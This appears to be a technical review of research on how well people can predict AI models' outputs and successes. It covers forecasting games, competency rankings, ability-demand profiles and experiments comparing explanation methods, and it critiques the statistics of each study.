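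Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose testing people on the concept itself. They want language models to teach people about themselves through conversation, while keeping track of what each person already understands. A concept can be any property that the model determines, such as whether it would refuse a request, whether it would call an answer good, or whether a position contains "superhuman chess concept 23". They write it as a function of an input x and an output y:

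c = f(x, y)

After the conversation, the person sees a new input, and sometimes an output, and predicts c. The tester compares this prediction with the model's value of c. For example, someone who has learned from the conversation that the model rates flowery language highly should be able to predict which new answers will get high ratings.

In the chess experiment, the grandmasters had to recognise an idea and calculate the move that followed from it. In this proposal, a player could just say whether concept 23 applies to a new position. Asking for the move as well would separate players who don't recognise the concept from those who recognise it but can't use it. The concept should apply to about half of the positions, so that a player can't do well by always saying "no".

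Kim and colleagues did not carry out such a test. For concepts whose true value nobody can compute, they suggest measuring whether people get better at the task, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. But a rating can rise for many other reasons, so it would be weaker evidence about any one concept.

They also expect the conversations to make experiments difficult, and suggest using language models in place of people for quick and cheap trials, although the aim is still to teach people. Each person's questions change what the model says next, so two people can receive very different lessons from the same starting instructions. The model may also be unable to explain accurately why it does well on some inputs and badly on others. A tester can give everyone the same new positions at the end to see who has learned the concept, but will find it much harder to tell which part of the conversation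 taught them.

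## Predicting where the model will succeed or fail

Suppose an AI model that answers questions about photographs is asked how many sheep are in a photograph of seven sheep. Someone who knows the model is bad at counting predicts that it will get the number wrong. The model answers "four", so they are right, but they couldn't have said which wrong number it would give. Someone else has noticed that the model answers "four" whenever there are more than four of anything. They can predict the answer itself, even if the photograph is too blurred for them to tell whether four is correct.

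Predicting whether a model will succeed is different from predicting its action. The two tasks coincide when there are only two possible answers and the person knows which is correct, because predicting failure then means predicting the other answer. When there are more than two, predicting failure rules out only the correct one.

A model's competencies are the kinds of task it does well or badly, such as counting objects or naming colours. They differ from knowledge components, which belong to the person taking the test. Someone deciding whether to give the model a job mainly needs to know its competencies, but a pedestrian in a delivery robot's path needs to know which way it will turn, whether or not that is the best route.

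### Ranking a model's competencies

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, tested whether people could learn what two such models were good at. VQA stands for visual question answering. The researchers sorted questions into four types, and both models found them difficult in the same order:

| Type of question | Older design (SVQA) | Newer design (SOBERT) |
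|---|---|---|
| Action (what is happening) | 81.2% | 88.4% |
| Attribute (such as a colour) | 70.8% | 86.6% |
| Object | 64.5% | 71.8% |
| Count | 45.8% | 60.1% |

Forty people, in four groups of ten, each watched one of the models answer 100 questions, in 25 rounds with one question of each type. They saw the model's five most probable answers and the probability of each. Two of the groups also saw attention maps, which highlight the parts of the image the model weighted most heavily when answering. After each round, people ranked the four questions by how well the model seemed to handle them, and the researchers correlated these rankings with the true order. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and random rankings would average 0.

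In the last few rounds, the correlation for the older model was 0.757 without the maps and 0.805 with them (p = 0.07). For the newer model, it was 0.611 without them and 0.921 with them (p = 0.000000037). The maps seem to have helped with the newer model, but the groups were tiny. Alipour and colleagues' p-value for the newer model is so small for 20 people that the calculation may have treated each person's repeated rankings as separate evidence.

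Even a perfect ranking is of limited use for forecasting single answers. The newer model got more than half of every type right, so someone who knew all four percentages would still forecast success every time. The percentages help only if people state probabilities. Someone who states the model's average accuracy over the four types, 77%, for every question can expect a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better). Using the right percentage for each type improves this only to 0.165. The remaining uncertainty is about which questions within each type the model will get right, which the ranking doesn't show.

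People may also be slow to accept that a model can be better at some tasks than others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, a 2023 study of how people judge themselves, other people and AI agents, found that participants overestimated the agents' performance relative to their own. Participants also expected an agent's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

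### Forecasting one answer at a time

Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, turned forecasting into an online game. Players see a question and enter the probability that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, will answer it correctly. The game scores them by log loss:

loss = −ln(probability the player gave to what happened)

A player who enters 50% loses 0.69 whatever the outcome. A player who assigns 90% to the true outcome loses 0.11, and one who assigns it 0.1% loses 6.91.

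Carlini's results page lists 28 questions with the average loss of other players on each. Entering 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and the players' average was worse than that on every question except the capital of France and a calculus problem. The mean loss across all 28 was about 1.40, so players would have done much better, on average, by entering 50% every time.

Most players could still have been right about GPT-4, because a few confident mistakes can greatly raise the average loss. If eight players in ten give 90% to the true outcome and the other two give it 0.1%, their average loss is 1.47. One player gave 99.9% to the true outcome on ten questions and lost almost nothing on them, but gave it 0.1% on three others, which made up 60% of the player's total loss. The game's results are therefore better evidence of overconfidence than of ignorance. Carlini also invites players to send in questions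 that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses. If he chose his own questions in the same way, they were harder to forecast than the questions people usually ask.

Carlini made the game in August 2023 about GPT-4 as it was at launch, and he warns that later models probably behave very differently. People who play it now are therefore tested on their understanding of an old model.

### Generalising from one answer to another

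People usually judge a model from a few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for how people form expectations about other questions from those answers. The function, b(x | x′, f), is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

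Their hypothetical example shows why this matters. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But if users see it solve a hard calculus problem and then trust it with all mathematics, they will give it single-variable problems, which it will get wrong. Users of the weaker model will see no mistakes because they trust it only with arithmetic.

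The researchers measured how people generalise through an online survey with questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would, and showed those more often. They collected 18,972 examples.

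BERT also learned to predict the revisions. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, it rates the first as more likely to change minds about 81% of the time. It predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds 46% of the time, and correct answers 32% of the time.

People's inferences were often reasonable but mistaken. In one pair of almost identically worded questions, players in a football match swap positions several times, and the model has to work out where one of them ends up. The language model Llama-2 70B got one question right, which made people more confident that it would get the other right, but it got the other wrong.

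The researchers then compared eight language models. For each of 500 pairs of questions, they used BERT to estimate b, what a person would believe, and checked whether the model was right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). The score for a pair is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

and they scale the total so that the best possible score is 1. The number α sets how much misplaced confidence counts. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 a threshold of 99%. Four of the models scored as follows:

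| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident about larger models, and that more capable models can therefore do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

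The scores support a weaker claim. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of a model's score comes from the questions it got wrong, and the score is roughly the average of 1 − b over those questions. Scores between 0.379 and 0.392 therefore mean that, on average, people would have given every model a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. On such questions, people would have been one or two percentage points more confident in GPT-4 than in the other models, a difference that could be due to chance with 500 pairs.

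GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold also does not show that people could forecast it better. Someone who gave every question a 62% chance of being answered correctly would score 0.50 with a model that is right half the time and 0.56 with one that is right three-quarters of the time. The results suggest that people's misplaced confidence did not shrink as models improved, but they do not clearly show that it grew.

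The beliefs in the comparison are also not direct forecasts, because BERT supplied them and the survey did not name any model, so participants couldn't use what they knew about GPT-4. BERT's input included whether the model had answered the earlier question correctly, but not which model it was. BERT will therefore tend to predict more confidence in a model that is right more often, even on the questions that model gets wrong. People who have used a model for months, however, may have learned where it fails.

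### Hard for people and hard for models

A forecaster could also consider how hard a question would be for a person. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a paper first released in 2023, cites a later finding that people's difficulty ratings predict well where language models succeed, but people don't make good use of those ratings when trying to spot a model's errors.

A more recent study, *SciPredict* (2026), fits the first half of that finding. It asked language models to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and human experts rated how difficult and how feasible each outcome was to predict. The models were more accurate on questions that the experts rated as easier and more feasible, while the models' own ratings were a poorer guide to their accuracy. However, the experts rated only the questions and did not forecast how any model would do.

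How hard people find a problem is an imperfect guide to whether a model will solve it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained a simple formula to predict whether a language model will get a mathematics or programming problem right, using the model's internal activity before it starts to answer. The difficulty the formula picks up is specific to each model and differs systematically from human judgements of difficulty. Someone who expects a model to struggle wherever people do will therefore make consistent mistakes.

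Asking a model whether it will succeed isn't a reliable substitute for human prediction. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), language models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. All of them overestimated their success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

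### Rating what each case demands

A question can be hard because it needs obscure knowledge, careful logic or a lot of patience, and a model may handle one of these but not another. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two cover how much time the question takes and how unusual it is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one.

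Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. That question might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for reasoning about quantities. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. The rule is meant to make a 4 on one scale comparable to a 4 on another, but the researchers leave checking it against people's actual success rates to future work.

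The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and had GPT-4o rate them all, using written descriptions and examples of each level. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

The next step is to measure a model's abilities. To measure knowledge of the natural sciences, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which was 4.3 for Llama-3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. That model should therefore succeed on somewhat more than half of the questions at level 4 and on most of those at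 level 2.

The method resembles item response theory, but it bases a question's difficulty on its description instead of other models' answers, so the tester can rate a question that nobody has tried. A model's ability score also depends much less on the choice of questions than its average accuracy does. For example, Llama-3.1 405B got 62% of the science questions right. If the researchers had repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, its average accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability score would still have been 4.3.

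Repeating this for every scale gives 18 numbers, which make up the model's ability profile. A tester can then compare the profile with the demands of a question. In an invented example from the 2025 preprint of the same paper, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

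The same comparison explains results that look contradictory. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, with 14 billion parameters, had abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for forming new concepts. It got 90.5% of the questions right on one mathematics test and 13.3% on another. A typical question on the easier test had levels of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while those on the harder test were around 4 and sometimes 5.

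### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues made their main forecasts by training a separate random forest for each of 15 language models, rather than by comparing profiles with demands. A random forest is a program that combines the outputs of many decision trees, here to estimate the probability of success. The inputs were a question's 18 ratings and the chance that a guess would be wrong (75% for a question with four options).

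They compared it with two programs that work from the text of the question. One was a language model with 8 billion parameters that they trained to forecast success. The other was a random forest that used an average of numerical codes for the words. The table shows how often each program would give the higher probability to the question that the model got right, if it had to compare one success with one failure. Guessing would score 0.5, as would giving every question the model's average accuracy. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

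| What the program used | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| Text, read by a language model | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| Text, as averaged word codes | 0.805 | 0.740 |

The ratings had no advantage over the language model on familiar tasks, but their performance dropped less on new ones. On new tasks, the probabilities based on the ratings differed from the actual success rates by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the language model. When the researchers left out a whole collection of tasks at a time, the score for the ratings fell to 0.75, and the scores for the other two programs fell much more.

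A score of 0.75 means the program would still put one pair in four in the wrong order. The preprint reports that most of the drop came from models that reason at length before they answer. Scores for these models fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Most leading models now reason this way, so the lower scores are probably more representative of them.

The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, already got 84% of the questions right. Zhou and colleagues had very few questions at level 5 or above, so they had to extrapolate any ability higher than that. They expect to need higher levels as models improve. They also removed questions on which two language models disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was correct, so the results may not apply to work that is hard to grade.

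### Whether a profile would help people

A profile could correct the tendency to expect a model that is strong in one ability to be strong in others. Someone who sees that a model scores 5 in logical reasoning and 2 in everyday knowledge has a reason not to trust it with every task just because it solved a hard puzzle. The profile would also show the demand most likely to cause a failure, which average accuracy can't do.

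Rating questions by hand would be slow. Zhou and colleagues' raters usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. At that speed, rating one question on all 18 scales would take 11 to 22 minutes. The preprint reports that six of the scales predict success almost as well as the full set, which would cut the time to 4 to 7 minutes. A language model could rate the questions instead, but then the random forest could use those ratings to estimate the probability of success, and the person might have nothing to add.

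The study tested whether people agree on the ratings, but did not ask anyone to predict a model's success from its profile. The random forest's accuracy is not evidence that people could do this, because the forest learned from thousands of the model's past results how to combine the ratings. A person would have to work out for themselves what happens when, for example, three demands are all just below the model's abilities.

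An experiment could give one group a model's average accuracy, another its profile, and a third both the profile and the ratings of each question. Everyone would forecast whether the model will correctly answer each of the same new questions, half of which it gets wrong, and the tester would compare their Brier scores with the random forest's. The tester could also ask what answer the model will give. The profile would be unlikely to help people predict the model's wrong answers, since it contains nothing about which wrong answer the model will choose.

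## Comparing explanations by what people can predict afterwards

Testers can compare explanations of any kind by giving different groups different information about a model and then setting them all the same test. Suppose a tester has two explanations of the delivery robot, M and C. One group reads M, another reads C, and a third reads neither. Everyone then predicts the same robot's routes on the same maps. The gain from an explanation is

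gain = accuracy of the group that read it − accuracy of the group that read neither

If the groups get 62%, 57% and 50% of the routes right, the gain is 12 percentage points for M and 7 for C. Without the third group, the tester would know that people given M scored 5 points higher than people given C, but not whether people had learned anything from either explanation. The third group should normally see the same example routes as the others, because people can learn a lot from examples alone.

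### Chance differences between people and between cases

Suppose each group has 30 people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of each gain is then

√(15² / 30 + 15² / 30) ≈ 3.9 points

Each 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or nearly 8 points, either side of the estimate. M's gain could plausibly be anything from 4 to 20 points, so M very probably taught people something. C's gain could be anything from −1 to 15, so C may have taught them nothing. M's lead over C could be anything from −3 to 13, so finding that M helped significantly and C didn't does not show that M is better.

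Testing the same people before and after an explanation usually gives a more precise estimate, because each person's general ability affects both scores and mostly cancels out. If the two scores correlate at 0.6, the changes in score have a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) ≈ 13.4 points. With 30 people, the interval extends only about 5 points either way. But practice can also raise the second score, so the tester still needs an untaught group that takes the test twice. Comparing M and C within the same people is harder, because they can't forget the mud rule before moving on to C.

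The measured gain also depends on which maps the tester happens to draw. Suppose an explanation of the mud rule raises accuracy by 50 points on maps where mud decides the route and has no effect on other maps. If mud decides the route on half of all the maps the robot will meet, the true gain is 25 points. If the tester draws ten maps at random, there is about a one in three chance that at least seven or at most three will be mud maps, and the measured gain would then be at least 35 points or at most 15. Recruiting a thousand more people wouldn't reduce this error, because they would all predict the robot's route on the same ten maps.

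Hase and Bansal allowed for both kinds of chance with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws people at random from the participants, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws cases the same way, then recalculates the gain. The spread of the gains over many repetitions gives the confidence interval. If the computer redrew only the people, the interval would reflect how much the gain might vary with different people, but not with different cases.

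### How the choice of cases decides the winner

Even a precise result depends on which kinds of case the test contains. Suppose M teaches only the mud rule, C teaches only the charger rule, and all readers learn their rule perfectly. The test uses the mud, charger and combined cases from the earlier table of four people. M's readers get only the mud cases right. C's readers get the charger and combined cases right. The untaught group always picks the shorter route, so it gets only the combined cases right.

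| Number of mud, charger and combined cases | Untaught | Read M | Read C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 and 2 | 2 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 1 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |
| 3, 5 and 2 | 2 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |

The explanations tie on the first test, M wins 7 to 3 on the second, and C wins 7 to 3 on the third, although people's knowledge is the same in all three. A developer who saw only the totals from one test could pick either explanation or conclude that they were interchangeable, depending on the test.

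The gains for each kind of case don't depend on the mix:

| Kind of case | Gain from M | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|
| Mud | +100 points | 0 |
| Charger | 0 | +100 points |
| Combined | −100 points | 0 |

M makes people worse at predicting the combined cases, but none of the totals show this. People who read C get those cases right, but so does the untaught group, so their correct answers aren't evidence that C helped.

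A developer can also use these figures to work out the overall gain for any other mix of cases, by multiplying each gain by its share of cases and adding the results. If mud decides 60% of the robot's real routes, chargers decide 30% and the rest are like the combined case, M's gain is 0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 50 points and C's is 30. Researchers should therefore report gains for each kind of sub-case as well as in total. If most cases require several rules, they can instead estimate what share of each group knows each rule.

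Breaking the results down by category requires more cases, because a gain based on two or three maps is very uncertain. It also gives researchers more chances to find a large difference by luck, so they should choose the categories before they see the results.

### Five kinds of explanation for two networks

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, using one neural network that classified film reviews and another that used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations worked as follows:

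- LIME listed five words or attributes and how strongly each had pushed the network towards its decision.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence made the same decision very likely.
- Decision Boundary changed the case step by step until the decision flipped, and showed the network's score at each step.
- Prototype showed the most similar of a set of stored examples, along with the features that mattered most to the match.
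- Composite combined the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded three of them and tested ten of the rest twice, with new data and a different explanation the second time. This made 39 tests across ten combinations of data and explanation, or about four people per combination.

Each person took a forward test and a counterfactual test, unless they had to leave early. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, its correct label, the network's decision and an altered version of the case, and predicted the decision on the altered version. They then predicted the same altered cases again with an explanation of the original decision. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the 95% interval:

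| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

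The columns for reviews and personal data each combine both tests, and the columns for the forward and counterfactual tests each combine both kinds of data. Before seeing the explanations, people predicted correctly 62.7% of the time on the reviews and 70.7% on the personal data. Grouped by test, the same results were 69.7% on the forward test and 63.1% on the counterfactual test.

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on personal data (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). If none of the explanations had any effect, about one interval in 20 would exclude zero by chance, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for 20 comparisons. The intervals are probably too narrow, because there were so few people per combination. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are wide, and say other explanations may have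 helped without their experiment detecting it.

The results don't show which explanation is best either. On personal data, LIME beat Composite by 11 points, the largest gap in that column, but the interval for the gap extends about 14 points either way if the two estimates are independent. Prototype is also hard to compare with the others because it is itself a neural network, so the people who saw its explanations seem to have predicted a slightly different model from everyone else.

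Composite included all the other explanations, and people rated it among the best, but they didn't clearly learn more from it. This may be because they had to read four explanations for every case. Prototype did well in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that its explanations may help only when people can see them next to the case.

The network classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words. An altered version kept those two words but replaced "sucks" with "bothers", and the network still classified it as positive. Among people who saw LIME or Prototype explanations, three out of six predicted this before seeing them and five out of six afterwards.

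The other altered review is the one quoted earlier about "a teary film". The original called the film "bittersweet", and two other words were also different. The network's decision switched from positive to negative, but only 7 of 13 people predicted this after seeing an explanation. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made a positive decision likely. The rule didn't cover reviews without that word, so even people who understood it perfectly had no basis for a prediction. LIME gave small weights to all the words that changed, which wrongly suggested the decision would stay the same.

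### Learning from examples alone

An earlier experiment suggests why the untaught group should see examples. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answered questions about photographs. They paid 280 people online to predict either whether the model would answer correctly or which of its 1,000 possible answers it would give. Each person worked with a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and 100 photographs. Some learned the outcome after each of the first 50 predictions. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

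Without feedback, people correctly predicted whether the model would succeed 62.7% of the time, slightly better than the 58.3% they would have scored by always predicting success. With feedback, they reached about 76%. On the harder task of predicting the model's exact answer, feedback raised accuracy from 21.3% to 51.1%. Always choosing the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4%, so people must have learned more than which answer was most common. For instance, they noticed that the model's count of people in a photograph depended on the general layout of the scene.

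The researchers also showed some people one of three explanations. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without naming the answers. The second was a set of attention maps over the image and the words of the question. The third, called Grad-CAM, highlighted the parts of the image that supported the most likely answer. None made a significant difference to either task, with or without feedback. In most of the comparisons, people could see the explanation of the case they were predicting. Any leakage would have made the explanations look more helpful, so it can't account for the lack of a gain.

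The bar chart may have contained too little information. A program that the researchers trained to predict failure from the five confidence values was right 61% of the time, no better than people without feedback or explanations. Another program, which used the confidence values for all 1,000 answers, was right 81% of the time. When an explanation doesn't help, a comparison like this can show whether people failed to use the information or the explanation never contained it. However, the programs learned from far more examples than the people did, so comparing their scores directly isn't fair.

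### Highlighted images of dogs, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues criticised Hase and Bansal's design in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. They objected mainly that practice could have affected the results. They also argued that showing people the correct labels serves no purpose and can mislead them. In their own experiment, each person saw only one kind of explanation and no correct labels.

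They studied attribution methods, which mark the parts of an input that mattered to the model's decision. On a photograph, the result looks like a heat map. They tested six such methods on three pairs of classes:

- Huskies and wolves, which the model told apart mainly by the background, such as snow or grass.
- Leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily distinguish by shape.
- Kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused.

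They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the results of 723, about 30 for each combination of method and pair of classes. Participants studied five images with the model's decisions and the heat maps, then predicted its decisions on seven new images without heat maps. Each participant did this three times and could look back at the images they had studied. One comparison group saw no heat maps, and another saw sham ones that marked whatever was most eye-catching in the image, regardless of the model.

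Colin and colleagues divide each group's accuracy by that of the group without heat maps. This ratio favours tests on which untaught people do badly. A rise from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.2, and a rise from 80% to 90% gives only 1.125. The normalized gain ranks the same two results the other way round. The table instead shows the plain difference in percentage points, averaged over the three rounds:

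| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | +4.0 | +9.6 | +0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | +9.5 | +8.3 | −1.3 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4 | +9.8 | −4.4 |
| Grad-CAM | +20.9 | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion | +13.3 | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| Gradient × Input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Sham | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |

Without heat maps, average accuracy was 61.6% on the dogs, 75.2% on the leaves and 59.9% on the foxes. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the dogs, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

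These results show that the case-mix problem occurs with real explanations. Grad-CAM beat Saliency by 17 points on the dogs but was 2 points behind on the leaves, a difference that could be due to chance. An average over the three pairs would favour Grad-CAM, mostly because one pair happened to be dogs in front of informative backgrounds.

Colin and colleagues then tried to explain why heat maps sometimes fail. They first checked how faithfully each method reflected the model by hiding the parts of the image it marked as most important and measuring how far the model's score fell. Methods that did well on this common measure were no more useful to people, and on the dogs and leaves, some of the least useful methods scored among the best. How complicated the heat maps looked didn't explain the failure on foxes either.

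The results did seem to depend on how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. A heat map can show that the model used a fox's ears, but not whether it used their shape, size or colour. With huskies and wolves, knowing that the model used the snow is enough to predict its answer. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways.

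The claim that a wrong explanation is worse than none is less convincing. The group that saw sham heat maps scored 3 points lower on the dogs and 4 points lower on the foxes than the group that saw no heat maps, but slightly higher on the leaves. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Examples as explanations

In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tested explanations made up of examples. They built a model that decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda by comparing it with patterns learned from training sentences. To explain a decision, they show the five training sentences closest to the patterns that most influenced it.

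Das and colleagues chose 20 sentences, half of which the model had classified wrongly, and asked people to predict its decision on each. One group saw the five sentences that explained the decision, and another saw five training sentences chosen at random. People could answer "definitely", "probably", "probably not", "definitely not" or "I have no idea". They were right 50% of the time with the explanations and 43.3% with the random sentences. Das and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people understand the model, and note that choosing among the five answers at random would score 40%.

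However, random choice scores 40% only because a fifth of the answers would be "I have no idea", which always counts as wrong. The model had called half of the sentences propaganda, so guessing randomly between yes and no would have scored 50%, the same as the group with explanations.

People also gave up more often with random sentences, saying they had no idea 23.3% of the time, compared with 8% with explanations. When they did make a prediction, they were right about 56% of the time with random sentences and 54% with explanations. The explanations made people more willing to answer, but there is no sign that they made the answers more accurate. Requiring a prediction on every case, as Hase and Bansal did, would have prevented this difference in how often people answered.

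### Machine-written lessons and chatbots

The experiments from 2018 to 2022 used models that choose from a fixed set of answers. Since then, researchers have increasingly used language models to write explanations or discuss them with people. Two experiments from 2025 measured what people learn this way, but neither tested whether they could predict a model's action.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people a strategy for finding faults. The title refers to a standard proposed in 1988, which requires a machine-learning system to use what it has learned to improve people's performance. They measure this improvement as the performance of people who receive the system's explanations minus that of people who learn from examples alone. This is the gain, calculated with another kind of score instead of prediction accuracy.

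In the main task, an electrical circuit has one faulty part, and people choose which point to test first. The best test divides the possible faults as evenly as it can. If a test separates a fraction p of them from the rest, the information it can be expected to provide, in bits, is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one fault from the other seven gives 0.54 bits. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test always earned 1 and a useless test earned 0. People then worked on similar problems, which involved blocked water pipes or finding a number in an ordered list. A high score means that someone chose informative tests, even if a program would have chosen different ones.

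To produce the machine-written explanations, one program learned logical rules for the strategy, two language models described the rules in plain English, and another combined the descriptions. Three language models, two of which had also written some of the explanations, graded the results, and the researchers chose from the best-graded quarter. For one part of the lesson, they had to pass over highly graded explanations that were wrong because they ignored the circuit's structure.

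Of the 144 people analysed, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also read the machine-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on the circuits (p = 0.32), the pipes (p = 0.85) or the lists (p = 0.41). A simple comparison between groups of 40 and 62 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a smaller benefit.

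Ai and colleagues then divided people by their score on the first problem. Among the 56 high scorers, those who read the experts' explanations did better on the circuits than those who learned from examples alone (p = 0.046) or read machine-written explanations (p = 0.038). On the lists, a similar advantage appeared only among high scorers who had spent longer reading. On the pipes, it appeared only on hard problems and among high scorers who had read quickly. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory, and each result depended on a different subgroup, which is a reason to doubt them.

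They also conclude that grades from language models don't predict how much people will learn. The evidence is indirect. The graders preferred the machine-written explanations to older hand-written ones for two other tasks, but the graders used the experts' explanations from this experiment as reference answers. Still, a high grade did not guarantee a measurable gain.

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people understand an explanation better if they can ask questions about it. They trained a chatbot called EMCEE to discuss four attribution methods, and compared it with LLaVA-1.5, the general-purpose model they built it from. Of 60 participants with no experience of research on explainable AI, 20 talked to EMCEE, 20 talked to LLaVA-1.5, and 20 spent 15 minutes rereading the explanations.

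Before and after this, everyone saw five photographs that three image classifiers had all labelled in the same way. For each photograph, they compared the classifiers' heat maps or similar explanations and picked the classifier they thought would be most accurate on new images. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Averaged over the four attribution methods, the results were:

| Group | Right choices before | Right choices after |
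|---|---|---|
| Reread the explanations | 45% | 47% |
| Talked to LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% |
| Talked to EMCEE | 46% | 67% |

Improvement differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.007), with the EMCEE group gaining about one more right choice out of five. Because all three groups took the test twice, practice alone can't explain why the EMCEE group improved more. People who talked to EMCEE also reported larger increases in understanding and trust. A review by Rong and colleagues likewise reports positive effects of interactivity. But only five people in each group of the EMCEE experiment saw any one attribution method, so the experiment provides little evidence about which method benefits most from conversation.

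Zhang and colleagues decided against a prediction task because people can classify ordinary photographs without any explanation. A tester can avoid this problem by balancing the cases, as Colin and colleagues did with the dogs and foxes. But heat maps didn't help people predict the model's answers on the foxes, and it isn't clear that a conversation about the heat maps would.

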